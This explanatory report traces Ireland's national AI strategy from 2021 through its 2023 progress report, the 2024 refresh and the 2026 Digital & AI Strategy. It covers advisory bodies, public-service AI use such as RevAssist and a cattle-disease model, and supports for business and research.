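# Ireland's National AI Strategy, "AI – Here for Good", and Its 2024 Refresh

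## What the 2021 strategy promised and what the 2024 refresh changed

"AI – Here for Good", Ireland's first national strategy for artificial intelligence, was launched by the Government on 8 July 2021. It covers how businesses and public bodies should adopt AI, the skills and infrastructure they would need, and how to keep the public's trust. The ministry that wrote it has changed its name twice since the work began and is now the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (here "the Department of Enterprise"). The department published a progress report in August 2023 and an updated version of the strategy, the refresh, on 6 November 2024. In February 2026 the Department of the Taoiseach, the prime minister's department, published a wider digital and AI strategy that runs to 2030.

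The EU passed its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, between the 2021 strategy and the 2024 refresh. The Act came into force in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit or health insurance. A middle group carries lighter duties, mostly to tell people they are dealing with AI. All other uses, such as transcription and stock control, carry few duties or none. The refresh, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Ireland's National AI Strategy* (2024), puts most Irish business use in this last group.

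### Consultation and launch

Ireland's strategy was partly a response to the Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence of December 2018, in which the EU urged each member state to draw up a national plan by mid-2019. The Irish Government committed to one in March 2019, in a jobs programme called Future Jobs Ireland, but missed the EU's date. Fora, in *Ireland is lagging behind its European neighbours in devising an AI strategy*, reported that several other states were also late, and quoted a government spokesperson who expected publication in the last quarter of 2019.

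The public consultation ran from 16 October to 7 November 2019. The Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation's *Public Consultation on the Development of a National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists 85 responses to an online questionnaire and seven written submissions. According to the Medical Independent, none of the seven came from a medical organisation, though a Department spokesperson told the newspaper that officials had consulted all relevant sectors extensively. Irish Tech News reported in *Public consultation on Artificial Intelligence* that the strategy was due to launch in early 2020, but it launched well over a year later than that.

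By then the Government was presenting the strategy as part of the recovery from the pandemic. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Taoiseach and Minister Troy launch Government Roadmap for AI in Ireland* (2021) describes the strategy as a deliverable of the Economic Recovery Plan, which aimed to have more than 2.5 million people in work by 2024. The Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, said at the launch that AI could double economic growth by 2035, according to the Irish Examiner's *Artificial intelligence does not represent a threat to jobs, Taoiseach says* (2021).

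The strategy has three headings and eight strands, or themed chapters. Each of the first seven strands has a list of strategic actions, which the Department assigned to named departments and agencies.

| Heading | Strand | A typical commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building public trust in AI | 1. AI and society | Appoint an AI Ambassador |
| | 2. A governance ecosystem that promotes trustworthy AI | Publish a roadmap for AI standards and assurance |
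| Leveraging AI for economic and societal benefit | 3. Driving adoption of AI in Irish enterprise | Set up an AI innovation hub as a first stop for firms |
| | 4. AI serving the public | Consider what safeguards public bodies need when they use AI |
| Enablers for AI | 5. A strong AI innovation ecosystem | Map AI research and innovation in Ireland |
| | 6. AI education, skills and talent | Review the skills that AI will call for over five to ten years |
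| | 7. A supportive and secure infrastructure for AI | Open up more government data for training and testing AI |
| | 8. Implementation of the strategy | Review the strategy and update its actions every year |

"Trustworthy AI" refers to seven requirements that an expert group of the European Commission drew up, including human oversight and transparency. The source for the annual update in the last row is Lewis (2021), *The National AI Strategy in a European Context*, a note for the library of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament.

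### The 2023 progress report as an audit

The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment published its first full account of delivery, *AI – Here for Good: Progress Report on the National AI Strategy*, on 10 August 2023, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's *Progress report on implementation of the National AI Strategy*. Of the strategy's 33 actions, the Department classed eight as complete, 24 as in progress and one as outstanding. For comparison, the last column below shows how many actions each strand has in the 2024 refresh.

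| Strand | 2021 actions | Complete by August 2023 | In progress | Outstanding | 2024 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Society | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2. Governance | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 3. Enterprise | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 4. Public service | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 5. Research and innovation | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 6. Skills | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7. Infrastructure | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
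| Total | 33 | 8 | 24 | 1 | 35 |

The map of AI research was the action still outstanding. The progress report has no chapter on Strand 8, so the Department did not grade its own arrangements for implementing the strategy.

The Department used the label "in progress" very broadly. One skills action with this label was to establish an expert group that would plan how to bring more women into AI careers. Two pages later, the Department wrote that the group had "not yet been established" and pointed instead to general schemes for women in science and technology. Two other actions marked "in progress" were to consider AI in a review of equality law and to review the work-permit rules for people with AI skills, but the text around the tables describes no step on either.

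The wording of the actions made this easy. Eleven of the 24 use a verb such as "consider", "examine", "explore" or "identify", so a meeting or a desk study is enough to count as progress. Another eight commit someone to promote, encourage, assist or continue something, and have no clear point of completion. The remaining five, including the women's expert group, would produce something an outsider could check.

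Still, some of the work behind the label was real. The Department reported 14,385 datasets from 136 public bodies on the national open data portal, 93% of them machine-readable. But the action also promised an AI Open Data Challenge, which the Department did not report holding.

Officials also marked as "complete" one action that was not fully delivered and another that was late. The first created the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum, a panel of business people, experts and officials, and gave it four jobs, including developing a national AI cluster to link multinationals with small firms. At the 2021 launch, the Department had listed the cluster as a key deliverable in its own right, but in the closing pages of the progress report the Government still "will evaluate" its potential. The second action, a skills review, was the only one of the 33 with its own deadline. The Department had promised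 it for 2021, and it came out in June 2022.

The eight completed actions are mostly appointments, memberships and publications, which is roughly what one would expect from a strategy's first two years. *AI strategy: Progress comes with need for overhaul*, in eolas Magazine, described the report as a set of important first steps and said the strategy would probably need an overhaul as new AI rules emerged.

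### What the refresh changed

The overhaul came fifteen months later. In the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Refreshed National AI Strategy* (2024), ministers attributed it to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, which sped up the spread of AI tools among consumers and firms, and to the EU AI Act, which settled the rules. The new document is 31 pages long, while the original was 73, according to Pham's *"AI: Here for Good"* (2021).

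The refresh keeps the three headings and the first seven strands, some with shorter titles. It drops the strand on implementation. The closest replacement is a line in the enterprise chapter that makes supporting implementation a priority for the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum. The Department set no timetable for reporting on the new actions.

The Department also did not go back over the 33 original actions and close them off. The State's 2021 commitment to investigate regulatory sandboxes, supervised schemes in which firms test AI systems with guidance from regulators, became a commitment to establish one. The refresh also commits to implementing the standards roadmap, which was published in 2023. The new list omits the review of equality law, the work-permit review, the AI cluster and the women's expert group, although an update of the skills study is to take account of EU targets on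 female participation. The refresh replaces the research map, which nobody had made, with a National AI Research Nexus, meant to give Ireland's separate AI research centres a common identity.

The refresh put more emphasis on using AI. Actions on enterprise rose from three to nine and actions on the public service from two to six, while those on governance fell from eight to four. These counts exaggerate the change a little, since the 2021 strategy combined several tasks into single enterprise and public-service actions, but the new material also reflects the shift. The Department devoted much of the enterprise chapter to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or software) and how small firms might use it. It promised a study of AI's effects on key sectors of the economy, a campaign to tell small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, firms with fewer than 250 employees) what help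 they could get, and a "safe space" for civil servants to experiment with AI tools. With the Act now law, the governance actions moved from negotiating rules in Brussels to applying them in Ireland and explaining them to businesses.

The infrastructure strand changed most. Its four actions in 2021 all concerned data: a framework for governing it in private firms, guidelines for sharing it within the public service, more open data in general, and more open climate datasets in particular. None of the three 2024 actions is about data. The first is a strategic review of high-performance computing, the large machines that researchers and firms need to train and run advanced models, with a commitment to implement its recommendations. The thinking was that a small country could get much of what it needed by using supercomputers shared by EU members. The second concerns electricity for large energy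 users, in practice largely data centres, and includes a look at "green energy parks" that would put them beside renewable generation. The third is an assessment of the cybersecurity risks of wider AI use. The chapter still discusses data as background, and there the Department refers the reader to a future data strategy for the public service.

The Department called data centres critical to AI but acknowledged that they use a great deal of power. It relied on a 2022 government statement about balancing their growth against climate goals, and argued that their large and predictable demand could encourage investment in wind farms. It also cited national goals of up to 80% renewable electricity by 2030 and 20 gigawatts of offshore wind by 2040, along with an initial €750 million in State equity for the grid operator, EirGrid. It is unclear whether renewable supply would arrive before the new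 demand, and the chapter does not estimate how much electricity AI would need.

The refresh is weakest on dates, budgets and targets. Only one of its 35 actions has a date. Enterprise Ireland, the agency that supports Irish-owned companies, is to put more emphasis on AI in a five-year strategy beginning in 2025, a date set by the agency's own planning cycle. None of the actions has a budget or a numerical target. The document does give figures elsewhere, such as €1.9 million a year for CeADAR, the State-backed centre for applied AI, and a goal of at least 75% take-up of AI, cloud computing and data analytics among businesses by 2030. But that goal comes from the 2022 national digital strategy, and the Department did not say how much any of the 35 actions should contribute to it. Each action names the bodies responsible, so a member of parliament would know which minister to question, but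 it is less clear what they could ask about an action such as making Ireland's voice heard in international forums.

### Lewis's comparison with the EU plan

Dave Lewis, a researcher in residence at the parliamentary library, had raised some of these problems within a month of the launch in 2021. He compared the strategy with the EU's Coordinated Plan, which the Commission had updated that April. The plan groups its proposals to member states into 17 areas, and Lewis scored the strategy on each from 1 to 5: 5 for new, funded actions, 4 for actions within existing national initiatives, 3 for reliance on EU or international schemes, 2 for planning under active consideration, and 1 for planning that had yet to begin.

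Sharing policy insights and funding innovative AI ideas each scored 5. Data, trust and the public sector each scored 4, while research capacity, skills and climate each scored 2. The five areas that scored 1 were all sectors: health, agriculture, robotics, transport, and law enforcement together with migration. The average across the 17 areas was about 2.6.

These marks are one reader's judgements, and they measure how far planning had got, not how good the plans were. Lewis based one of the two top marks, a 5 for sharing policy insights, partly on promises. The Government had published a strategy, planned an advisory board and undertaken to update the strategy annually, but the progress report took two years to appear. The low marks for sectors look more reliable, because they are based on an absence that anyone can check in the text.

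Lewis drew two main criticisms from the exercise. First, he asked how the State would coordinate AI in business with AI in public bodies, since a different board was responsible for each. Second, he wanted plans for particular sectors, starting with health and agriculture. He also noted that the EU plan went further than Ireland's on skills, because it stressed retraining people whose work automation would change as well as training people who build AI.

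The refresh addressed the skills point best. The Department cited studies suggesting that AI would affect about a third of employment in Ireland, accepted that workers would need new capabilities, and committed to expanding retraining. The refresh did less about coordination. A few actions connect business and the State, for instance by pointing public bodies towards CeADAR or using public procurement to support innovative small firms. But no body is responsible for coordinating the two, and the implementation strand, where such a body would naturally have fitted, had been dropped. For sectors, the Department offered a study to identify uses of AI in each one and recommend policies. Neither the Department of Health nor the Department of Agriculture is named against any of the 35 actions.

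Sector plans followed slowly. In 2026 the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment was still gathering views from manufacturing, tourism and construction firms for the first phase of a sectoral strategy, according to its *Targeted sectoral consultation on enterprise adoption of artificial intelligence*. That phase does not include agriculture. The consultancy Accenture was carrying out the underlying study, which also covered how the Department might help information-technology services adapt.

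### The strategy to 2030

That sectoral strategy is now a commitment in the Government's Digital & AI Strategy, published on 18 February 2026. In 2025 the Government began updating its national digital strategy and decided that the new version should cover AI. The Department of the Taoiseach ran a consultation, and the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, responded with *AIAL's Comments Submitted to the Stakeholder Consultation* (Pandit and Nwachukwu, 2025). The new strategy has 20 objectives and 90 deliverables, which extend well beyond AI to broadband, online safety and digital health records (Department of the Taoiseach, *Government Publishes new Digital & AI Strategy*, 2026).

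Many of the AI commitments in the Department of the Taoiseach's *Digital Ireland* (2026) carry over from earlier plans. It again includes a regulatory sandbox, with a first phase due in 2026, five years after the State first said it would look into the idea. It also commits to expanding CeADAR, whereas the refresh proposed only to examine options for doing so. The computing review has become a national strategy for advanced computing, due at the end of 2026, alongside a national supercomputer, CASPIr. A new AI research centre "of scale" is planned for the second half of 2026, and a larger national centre for research, technology and infrastructure by 2029. The additions include the AI Office of Ireland, which coordinates enforcement of the EU AI Act.

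The new strategy is much more specific than the refresh. An appendix gives a timeline and lead department for each deliverable, though it has no column for cost. Of the 19 enterprise deliverables, 13 have a date or a fixed period, five are marked only "ongoing", and one combines the two. The Mondaq commentary *Ireland publishes new National Digital and AI Strategy* singles out this operational detail, along with the decision to run delivery from the Taoiseach's department.

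A chapter on implementation has also returned. In the Government of Ireland's *Strategy Implementation & Stakeholder Engagement* (2026), ministers promise to track progress regularly with a focus on outcomes, report openly, and have a Cabinet committee oversee the work, supported by a group of senior officials. This partly addresses Lewis's point about coordination, since business and the public service now answer to the same centre. The chapter does not set how often the government will report to the public.

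The Government's tone on jobs has changed too. In 2021 Martin's message as Taoiseach was that AI did not threaten employment. In 2026, when he was Taoiseach again, the Department of the Taoiseach's *Introduction: Vision and Ambition* recognised a risk that AI will displace workers. It cites research that finds Ireland more exposed to disruption than other advanced economies, with women and younger workers more likely to hold the exposed jobs.

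The Government has not made clear whether the 2030 strategy replaces "AI – Here for Good". The Department of the Taoiseach writes that it will "build on" the earlier strategy, with a footnote to the refresh, and calls the new text an updated national strategy. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Digital and AI Strategy*, a web page from after the launch, presents all three documents one after another and still describes the 2021 strategy in the present tense as a roadmap. The Government does not appear to have withdrawn any of them. In practice the 2026 text has taken over, because it has the dates, the Cabinet committee and the newer versions of the main commitments. A 2024 action with no counterpart in the 2026 text is still official policy on paper, but it has no deadline and no published arrangement for reporting on it.

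## The AI Ambassador, the Advisory Council and AI in the public service

The first action in the 2021 strategy was to appoint an AI Ambassador to talk to the public and businesses about the technology. The Department of Enterprise (2021) advertised the post on 26 October 2021 and gave applicants until 12 November. It asked for expertise in how businesses adopt AI, experience of running digital projects with it, and a record of public speaking and media work, but not for a background in law, ethics or public policy. The post was unpaid apart from travel expenses and lasted a year, with an option to renew.

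Robert Troy, a junior minister in the Department of Enterprise, appointed Patricia Scanlon as Ireland's first AI Ambassador in May 2022. Scanlon had worked on speech recognition at Bell Labs and IBM before founding SoapBox Labs, an Irish company that makes voice technology for children. In the Department's *Minister Troy appoints Ireland’s first Artificial Intelligence Ambassador*, Troy said that many people and businesses ignored AI or feared it, and Scanlon would help to demystify it. Her main task was to lead a national conversation about AI. She also joined the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum.

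The Department of Enterprise's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ambassador Report on first year of activity* lists 20 engagements and 13 media items. Six of the engagements were meetings of official groups, four of the Forum and two of a working group drafting principles for AI in the public service. Most of the others were conferences for business, technology or public-sector audiences. The main exception was the National Youth Assembly on AI in October 2022, where Scanlon ran a workshop and young people drew up recommendations for the Government. In April 2023 she met OECD and UNESCO officials in Paris. The wider public would mostly have come across her in the media. Eight of the 13 media items date from February 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made AI a news story. The Department did not report whether any of this changed what people knew or thought about AI.

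Scanlon used the post to argue for regulation. In RTÉ's *AI ambassador says investment needed for ethical AI systems*, from May 2023, she called for properly resourced regulators and public investment in "counter-technologies", such as tools that detect AI-generated images and text. She wanted Irish researchers to work more on reducing AI's harms, even where it brought no immediate profit. She said that a few years earlier she would have doubted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive in her lifetime, but that now nobody knew.

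She made a similar argument in The Irish Times' *‘I’m a realist’* (2024). She said that medicine and finance were heavily regulated and still innovated, and that social media had shown what happened when companies asked the public to trust them. She was also unconvinced that AI would create new jobs just because earlier technologies had, and asked whether retraining was practical for everyone who might need it.

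She was more optimistic about bias, which she put down to careless choice of training data. She thought a well-built system could judge a CV objectively by ignoring the applicant's gender and address. That seems too simple, because a school's name can reveal much the same thing as an address. An employer would still have to test how the system treated different groups.

### Could a champion give independent advice?

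There are good reasons to doubt that the AI Ambassador gave the Government independent advice. The Department of Enterprise's terms of reference, *AI Ambassador*, state that the Ambassador would "champion the Government's AI strategy". The department that had written the strategy also chose the Ambassador, supported her work and decided whether to renew her term. Scanlon headed an AI company for much of her time in the post, so she had a commercial interest in how people saw the technology. The Department said that she advised on policy through regular updates to officials, but it did not describe any of that advice in its account of her first year.

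On the other hand, Scanlon had no salary to protect, and she knew the technology better than most of the officials she was advising. She also publicly asked for money to be moved from advancing AI to containing its harms, which someone who only wanted to promote AI would probably not have done. The two jobs are arguably compatible, since people are more likely to trust an ambassador who admits to risks.

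Her statements are still a weak test of independence, because the Government also favoured regulation and was helping to negotiate the EU AI Act at the time. Advice that ministers did not want to hear would be a stronger test. The account of her first year contains no such disagreement, but one arose over facial recognition after she became chair of the AI Advisory Council.

### The AI Advisory Council

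The Department of Enterprise planned the Council as an extension of the Ambassador's role, with the Ambassador as chair. Its *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2023) gave the Council three functions: to answer requests from the Government, to advise on subjects of its own choosing, and to speak to the public about trustworthy AI. The second gave the Council more formal freedom than the Ambassador had, though the Department told members to avoid duplicating policies already under way. Members would write their own papers, and the Department would provide the secretariat. The work would take five to 15 days a year, again without pay.

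In October 2023 the minister told the Oireachtas that several hundred people had applied to join the Advisory Council, and promised that its membership would include someone with a workers' perspective. The Department had expected to appoint between seven and nine members, but the minister chose 14, for an initial term of two years. They first met on 17 January 2024. Scanlon's term as Ambassador ran until May 2024, so for a few months she held both posts.

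The Department of Enterprise's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council will provide independent expert advice to government* lists all 14 members. Six were mainly academics, in computing, law, economics and cognitive science. Six, including Scanlon, came from companies, among them OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and the retailer Primark. The other two were a lawyer specialising in AI and Bernard Harbor, a former head of communications at the trade union Fórsa, who supplied the workers' perspective. The Department issued a second call for members, *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2024), and the membership changed in November 2024, according to gov.ie's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council*.

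All members served as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. But a member who works for OpenAI or Amazon still has an employer that gains or loses from Irish AI policy, and the 2023 call contains no rule about declaring interests. However, a council without anyone from the industry would have known less about what companies were building, and the academics and the former union official had no product to sell. The Council reported to a Cabinet committee on the economy as well as to individual ministers, so its advice at least went beyond the department that ran it.

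### What the Council advised

The Government lists five Council publications on gov.ie: a general report, separate papers on police facial recognition, education and the creative sector, and recommendations on AI-generated intimate images made without consent. The general report came out in February 2025. According to Irish Legal News' *Ireland’s AI Advisory Council publishes landmark recommendations*, it covers six areas the Government had asked the Council to examine, including skills and work.

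The Advisory Council's advice on facial recognition was its most critical of government plans. Ministers intended to let An Garda Síochána, the national police, use software to match faces in CCTV footage, which would save officers much viewing time. The police were not yet using it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the advice. The Council warned of "gradual mission creep" towards mass surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *AI advisory group warns of potential for mass surveillance* (2025). It also judged that research the police had cited to support the technology fell short of the standard needed, as The Irish Times' *Schools told to prepare for AI in class* (2025) reported.

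The Council set conditions for the plan rather than asking ministers to drop it, and eolas Magazine's *AI Advisory Council recommendations to secure Ireland’s position in the AI ecosystem* summarises them. Any law should give a clear legal rationale for each use and set limits on it. The State should buy the software under a dedicated procurement framework, have it independently evaluated in real conditions before buying or deploying it, and arrange regular independent audits afterwards. The evaluation is probably the most important condition, because a system that matches clear, well-lit photographs may do much worse on CCTV, and a false match can make a suspect of someone who was never at the scene.

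The Council told schools to prepare for AI in class because methods of detecting it would not work. It also wanted AI training for teachers and equal access to the tools, according to Irish Tech News. For the creative sector, it proposed measures to protect creators and deal with misuse of AI. It called for a law against deepfakes of people and an urgent national debate on data sovereignty, meaning how far Ireland should control its own data and AI systems, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI advisory council report calls for law to ban 'deepfakes' of people*.

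Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, replied in general terms that the reports raised important issues. The Government does not appear to have answered the papers individually, so it is hard to tell which advice it accepted. Some of the advice matched existing policy. For instance, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment had already promised in the refresh to make AI literacy part of the national literacy strategy for schools. But the Council also asked ministers to meet conditions before going ahead with facial recognition, and it is unclear from Burke's reply whether they intended to do so.

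The Council's position in late 2026 is also unclear. Its initial term ran out in January 2026, and the Department had said in 2023 that it would decide the Council's future before then. In August 2026 the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment appointed two "former members" of the Council, Deirdre Ahern and Alan Smeaton, to the board of the new AI Office of Ireland. The Law Society of Ireland's *Mary Doyle first chair of Ireland’s AI Office* describes them the same way. The phrase could mean that the Council had ended, or only that the two had left it.

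### Rules for officials

In May 2023, when government departments had different policies on tools such as ChatGPT, the junior minister Ossian Smyth told RTÉ that more detailed guidelines would come within weeks. The National Cyber Security Centre took on advising public bodies about generative AI. One worry was that officials would type confidential data into outside systems. Meanwhile, a working group of officials and AI experts, including Scanlon, was drafting principles for the whole public service. In November 2023 the minister told the Oireachtas that the Department of Enterprise would work on the principles with the Department of Public Expenditure.

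In January 2024, the Government committed to making every AI application in the public service comply with the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. These are human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. It issued interim guidelines at the same time. Detailed guidelines reflecting the EU AI Act were still in preparation when the refresh came out that autumn.

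The commitment applies to tools that public bodies buy as well as those they build, and to minor uses as well as serious ones. For example, a local authority might want a chatbot to answer questions about housing. Under the seven requirements, an official would need to find out how often the chatbot gives wrong answers, whether it does worse for some groups, such as people with limited English, and where tenants' personal data goes. Tenants should know that they are talking to a machine and have a way to reach a person, and someone at the authority has to answer for mistakes.

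In the refresh, the Government gave the Department of Public Expenditure the job of publishing the guidelines, but it did not name anyone to confirm that a particular tool met the requirements. That leaves the judgement largely to the body that wants to use the tool, which may be under pressure to save time or money. For high-risk uses, the EU AI Act adds legal duties, with regulators to enforce them.

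Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions*, reported that civil servants may use certain AI tools but may not use AI to generate answers to journalists or to TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament. The ban makes sense because ministers are accountable to parliament for those answers. The evidence that staff follow it comes from the departments themselves.

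Guidelines also depend on officials who understand the technology. By August 2023 the Department of Public Expenditure was funding a university-level certificate in AI for public servants, which had run three times, and maintaining a network of about 150 people in 54 public bodies. Some who took the certificate proposed projects, and officials worked with CeADAR to choose which to develop. By the time of the refresh, about 500 public servants had taken part in targeted training, including a masterclass for senior leaders and a course called AI Essentials for senior managers. That is a small share of a public service with several hundred thousand staff, though starting with managers is reasonable if they approve new tools.

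### RevAssist

One tool already in use is RevAssist, an internal service at the Revenue Commissioners, Ireland's tax authority. It helps staff find rules in more than 1,500 manuals on taxes, duties and levies. Staff type a question in ordinary language, and a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes a summary that cites the manuals it used. Revenue built the interface so that it could swap in better models as they appeared.

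This is a sensible place for the State to start, because the user is a trained official, the sources are Revenue's own documents, and the references let staff check an answer before they rely on it. However, staff may not check. A summary can leave out an exception, and an official who trusts it may pass the error on to a taxpayer who never knows that AI was involved. In the refresh, the Department of Enterprise gave no figures for accuracy, use or time saved. It would help to know how often the answers are wrong and how often staff open the manual.

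### The cattle model

The State's most detailed published result concerns bovine tuberculosis, a serious cattle disease. According to the 2023 progress report, more than 4,000 farmers have an outbreak in their herds each year, and the national eradication programme costs about €100 million annually. The Department of Agriculture and IBM used a sample of 6.8 million test results to build a machine-learning model that predicts which animals are at risk, so that vets can test those animals first.

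The model correctly predicted, 385 days ahead, the status of 10,940 cattle that tested positive and 2,114,368 that tested negative. Officials concluded that future risk can be predicted for individual animals. These figures count only the correct predictions. The progress report does not give the number of animals that tested positive after the model predicted they would test negative, or the number that tested negative after it predicted they would test positive.

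Without them, nobody can work out the two rates that matter most:

- Detection rate = 10,940 ÷ (10,940 + animals missed)
- False-alarm rate = animals wrongly flagged ÷ (animals wrongly flagged + 2,114,368)

Each formula has an unknown. The table below replaces the unknowns with two sets of invented errors, both of which fit the published figures exactly.

| | Good model | Poor model |
| --- | --- | --- |
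| Test-positive cattle predicted correctly (published) | 10,940 | 10,940 |
| Test-negative cattle predicted correctly (published) | 2,114,368 | 2,114,368 |
| Test-positive cattle missed (invented) | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Test-negative cattle wrongly flagged (invented) | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Detection rate | 91.6% | 26.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 19.1% |
| Share of flagged cattle that test positive | 52.2% | 2.1% |

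A vet could make good use of the first model. With the second, about 98 of every 100 flagged animals would test negative, and most of the animals that later tested positive would have gone unflagged.

Even knowing how many animals were in the evaluation would not show how many errors were missed animals and how many were false alarms. Subtracting the 2,125,308 correct predictions from the total would give only the number of errors.

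The two million correct negatives are also less impressive than they look. Healthy cattle greatly outnumber infected ones, so a rule that declared every animal clear would have got all of those negatives right without detecting any infection. Because of the same imbalance, wrongly flagging just 1% of the test-negative cattle would produce about 21,400 false alarms, nearly twice the number of animals the model correctly flagged.

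The model may still be good. The Department of Agriculture presumably has the missing numbers, and it planned to check the model against newer data, then try it with vets. In the refresh a year later, the Government listed predicting disease outbreaks in herds among the uses of AI already under way in the public service, but gave no pilot results. A useful result would include all four counts and a comparison with a simple rule, such as first testing herds with a recent outbreak.

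The progress report's other case study was at an earlier stage. The Health Service Executive, which runs public healthcare, planned to use AI to turn doctors' free-text notes on kidney patients into structured records. In a survey of kidney centres, only 15% used the existing system for audit or research, partly because staff had to go through the notes by hand. The report listed only expected benefits for the project.

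### Jobs and the autumn 2026 debate

By autumn 2026 the debate had turned to AI's effect on public-service jobs. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, said of the labour market in general that some areas of work "won't take as many humans", according to The Irish Times' *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth* (2026). A few days later the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, said that AI would not displace people in the public service, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). He announced a forum on AI's effects at work and urged critics to pay more attention to the benefits. The same week he brought Cabinet a plan for a committee on AI that he would chair, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026).

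The two statements can both be true. If AI does part of an official's work, the State can move that person to other duties, or leave the post empty when they retire. Neither involves a redundancy, but leaving posts empty still means fewer public-service jobs, and Martin's assurance does not clearly rule that out. The Irish Congress of Trade Unions worried that "catastrophising" about job losses would get in the way of improving the quality of jobs, and its general secretary, Owen Reidy, wanted workers to have a central role as workplaces changed, according to The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026).

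In November, officials drew up a paper on AI and public-service reform for a Cabinet committee. According to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026), they argued that AI should prompt ministers to rethink how government operates and should bring better services and shorter waiting times. This is a much bigger change than helping tax officials search their manuals. It also makes Martin's assurance harder to keep, because a department that redesigns a service around AI will probably need different staff, and perhaps fewer of them. Waiting times, at least, are easy to measure if departments record them before they introduce the tools.

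## Support for business, research and skills

The Government wants both public bodies and private firms to adopt AI, and it aims most of its practical help at small firms. A furniture maker with 20 employees that wants to predict orders and waste less timber would probably start with the Grow Digital Portal, a free government website. The firm would answer questions about its use of technology and get a scorecard with suggested improvements. It could then apply for a Grow Digital voucher from its Local Enterprise Office, which supports small businesses. The voucher is worth up to €5,000, twice the earlier limit, and is open to firms with up to 50 employees, whether or not they export. Local Enterprise Offices also provide consultants to help firms of this size choose technology.

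Firms can spend the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's voucher on payroll software, online booking or cybersecurity as well as AI, so the number of vouchers issued would be a poor measure of AI use. The voucher would cover subscriptions to ready-made tools, but probably not a forecasting system built around a firm's own sales records.

A small furniture maker, for example, could go to CeADAR for help with AI. The centre runs courses such as "AI for Executives" and "AI Essentials for Everyone", and teaches firms to build a chatbot with open-source tools. Its "test before invest" service first assesses how well a firm already uses digital technology. Staff then attend workshops to plan a proof of concept, or small trial version, and CeADAR can support the project itself. Before paying for a full system, the owner could learn that the firm's sales records are too patchy to base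 predictions on. This service is probably the most useful part of the offer, since a failed project can do a small firm real damage. CeADAR also helps firms look for investment through workshops and an online platform, and it planned a nine-month mentoring programme for 12 companies in 2024/25.

CeADAR provides these services as a European Digital Innovation Hub. The EU supports a network of these hubs to help small firms and public bodies adopt digital technology, at little or no cost to them. Ireland has four:

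- CeADAR, which concentrates on AI and receives €1.9 million a year as a hub
- FactoryxChange, led by Irish Manufacturing Research in Mullingar, which works with factories
- ENTIRE, led by the Tyndall National Institute in Cork, which helps firms improve their processes with sensors and connected devices
- DATA2SUSTAIN, led by Atlantic Technological University in Sligo, which works on sustainability with firms in the north and west

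Between 2023 and early 2026 the hubs delivered over 1,400 services to almost 800 SMEs and more than 160 public bodies, according to the Department of the Taoiseach. That is about one and a half services per organisation, so many probably took only one course or assessment. The SMEs helped are also a small share of the several hundred thousand in Ireland, and the Department did not say how many of them went on to use AI. The hubs have a further €23 million for 2026 to 2029, when they are to offer more help with AI. Officials were also reviewing whether the Local Enterprise Offices' digital supports work, and the findings would be useful before the State expands those supports.

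### Research funding and the missing Nexus

The State funds the development of new AI products mainly through general innovation schemes. The largest scheme with published AI figures is the €500 million Disruptive Technologies Innovation Fund, in which partnerships of companies and researchers compete for grants. According to the 2023 progress report, the fund's first five calls awarded €131.7 million to 39 projects involving AI, an average of about €3.4 million each. The third call was the largest, with €40.6 million for 12 projects. The fifth awarded €4.1 million to a single project because it was open only to manufacturing.

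A year later, in the refresh, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment reported that 44% of the €370 million allocated so far was for projects "with an AI component". That is about €163 million, or €31 million more than the 2023 total. The increase could reflect new grants, a broader definition, or both. Neither figure measures spending on AI alone, because the 2023 category also included robotics and a project's whole grant counts even if AI is a small part of the work.

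The fund has supported a range of projects. One partnership got €2.1 million to build software that tracks progress on construction sites, and another got €1.5 million for an app that delivers therapy to people with an overactive bladder. The Department described what each product was meant to do but did not say whether anyone had bought or used it. In the refresh, it promised to review the fund's effect on AI research, which could provide that information.

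Enterprise Ireland's Innovation Partnership Programme helps companies pay for research. It supported 82 companies in 2021 and 2022, and 31 of them had AI-related projects. The State funds research centres that also train specialists. One of them, Insight, produced more than 1,000 PhD graduates in ten years.

The refresh promised a National AI Research Nexus, which was supposed to use collaboration agreements to link university-based centres that do more fundamental work, such as Insight and ADAPT, with centres that work closer to the market, such as CeADAR. In principle, a company with a hard problem could then approach one network and reach whichever group had the right expertise.

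The Nexus does not appear to have been created, at least under that name. It is not among the 18 key AI deliverables at the front of the 2030 strategy, where the nearest equivalent is the planned AI research centre "of scale". In the same document, 15 months after the refresh, the Department of the Taoiseach wrote that Enterprise Ireland and two other agencies were still "creating structures" to improve collaboration between centres.

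### What counts towards 75%?

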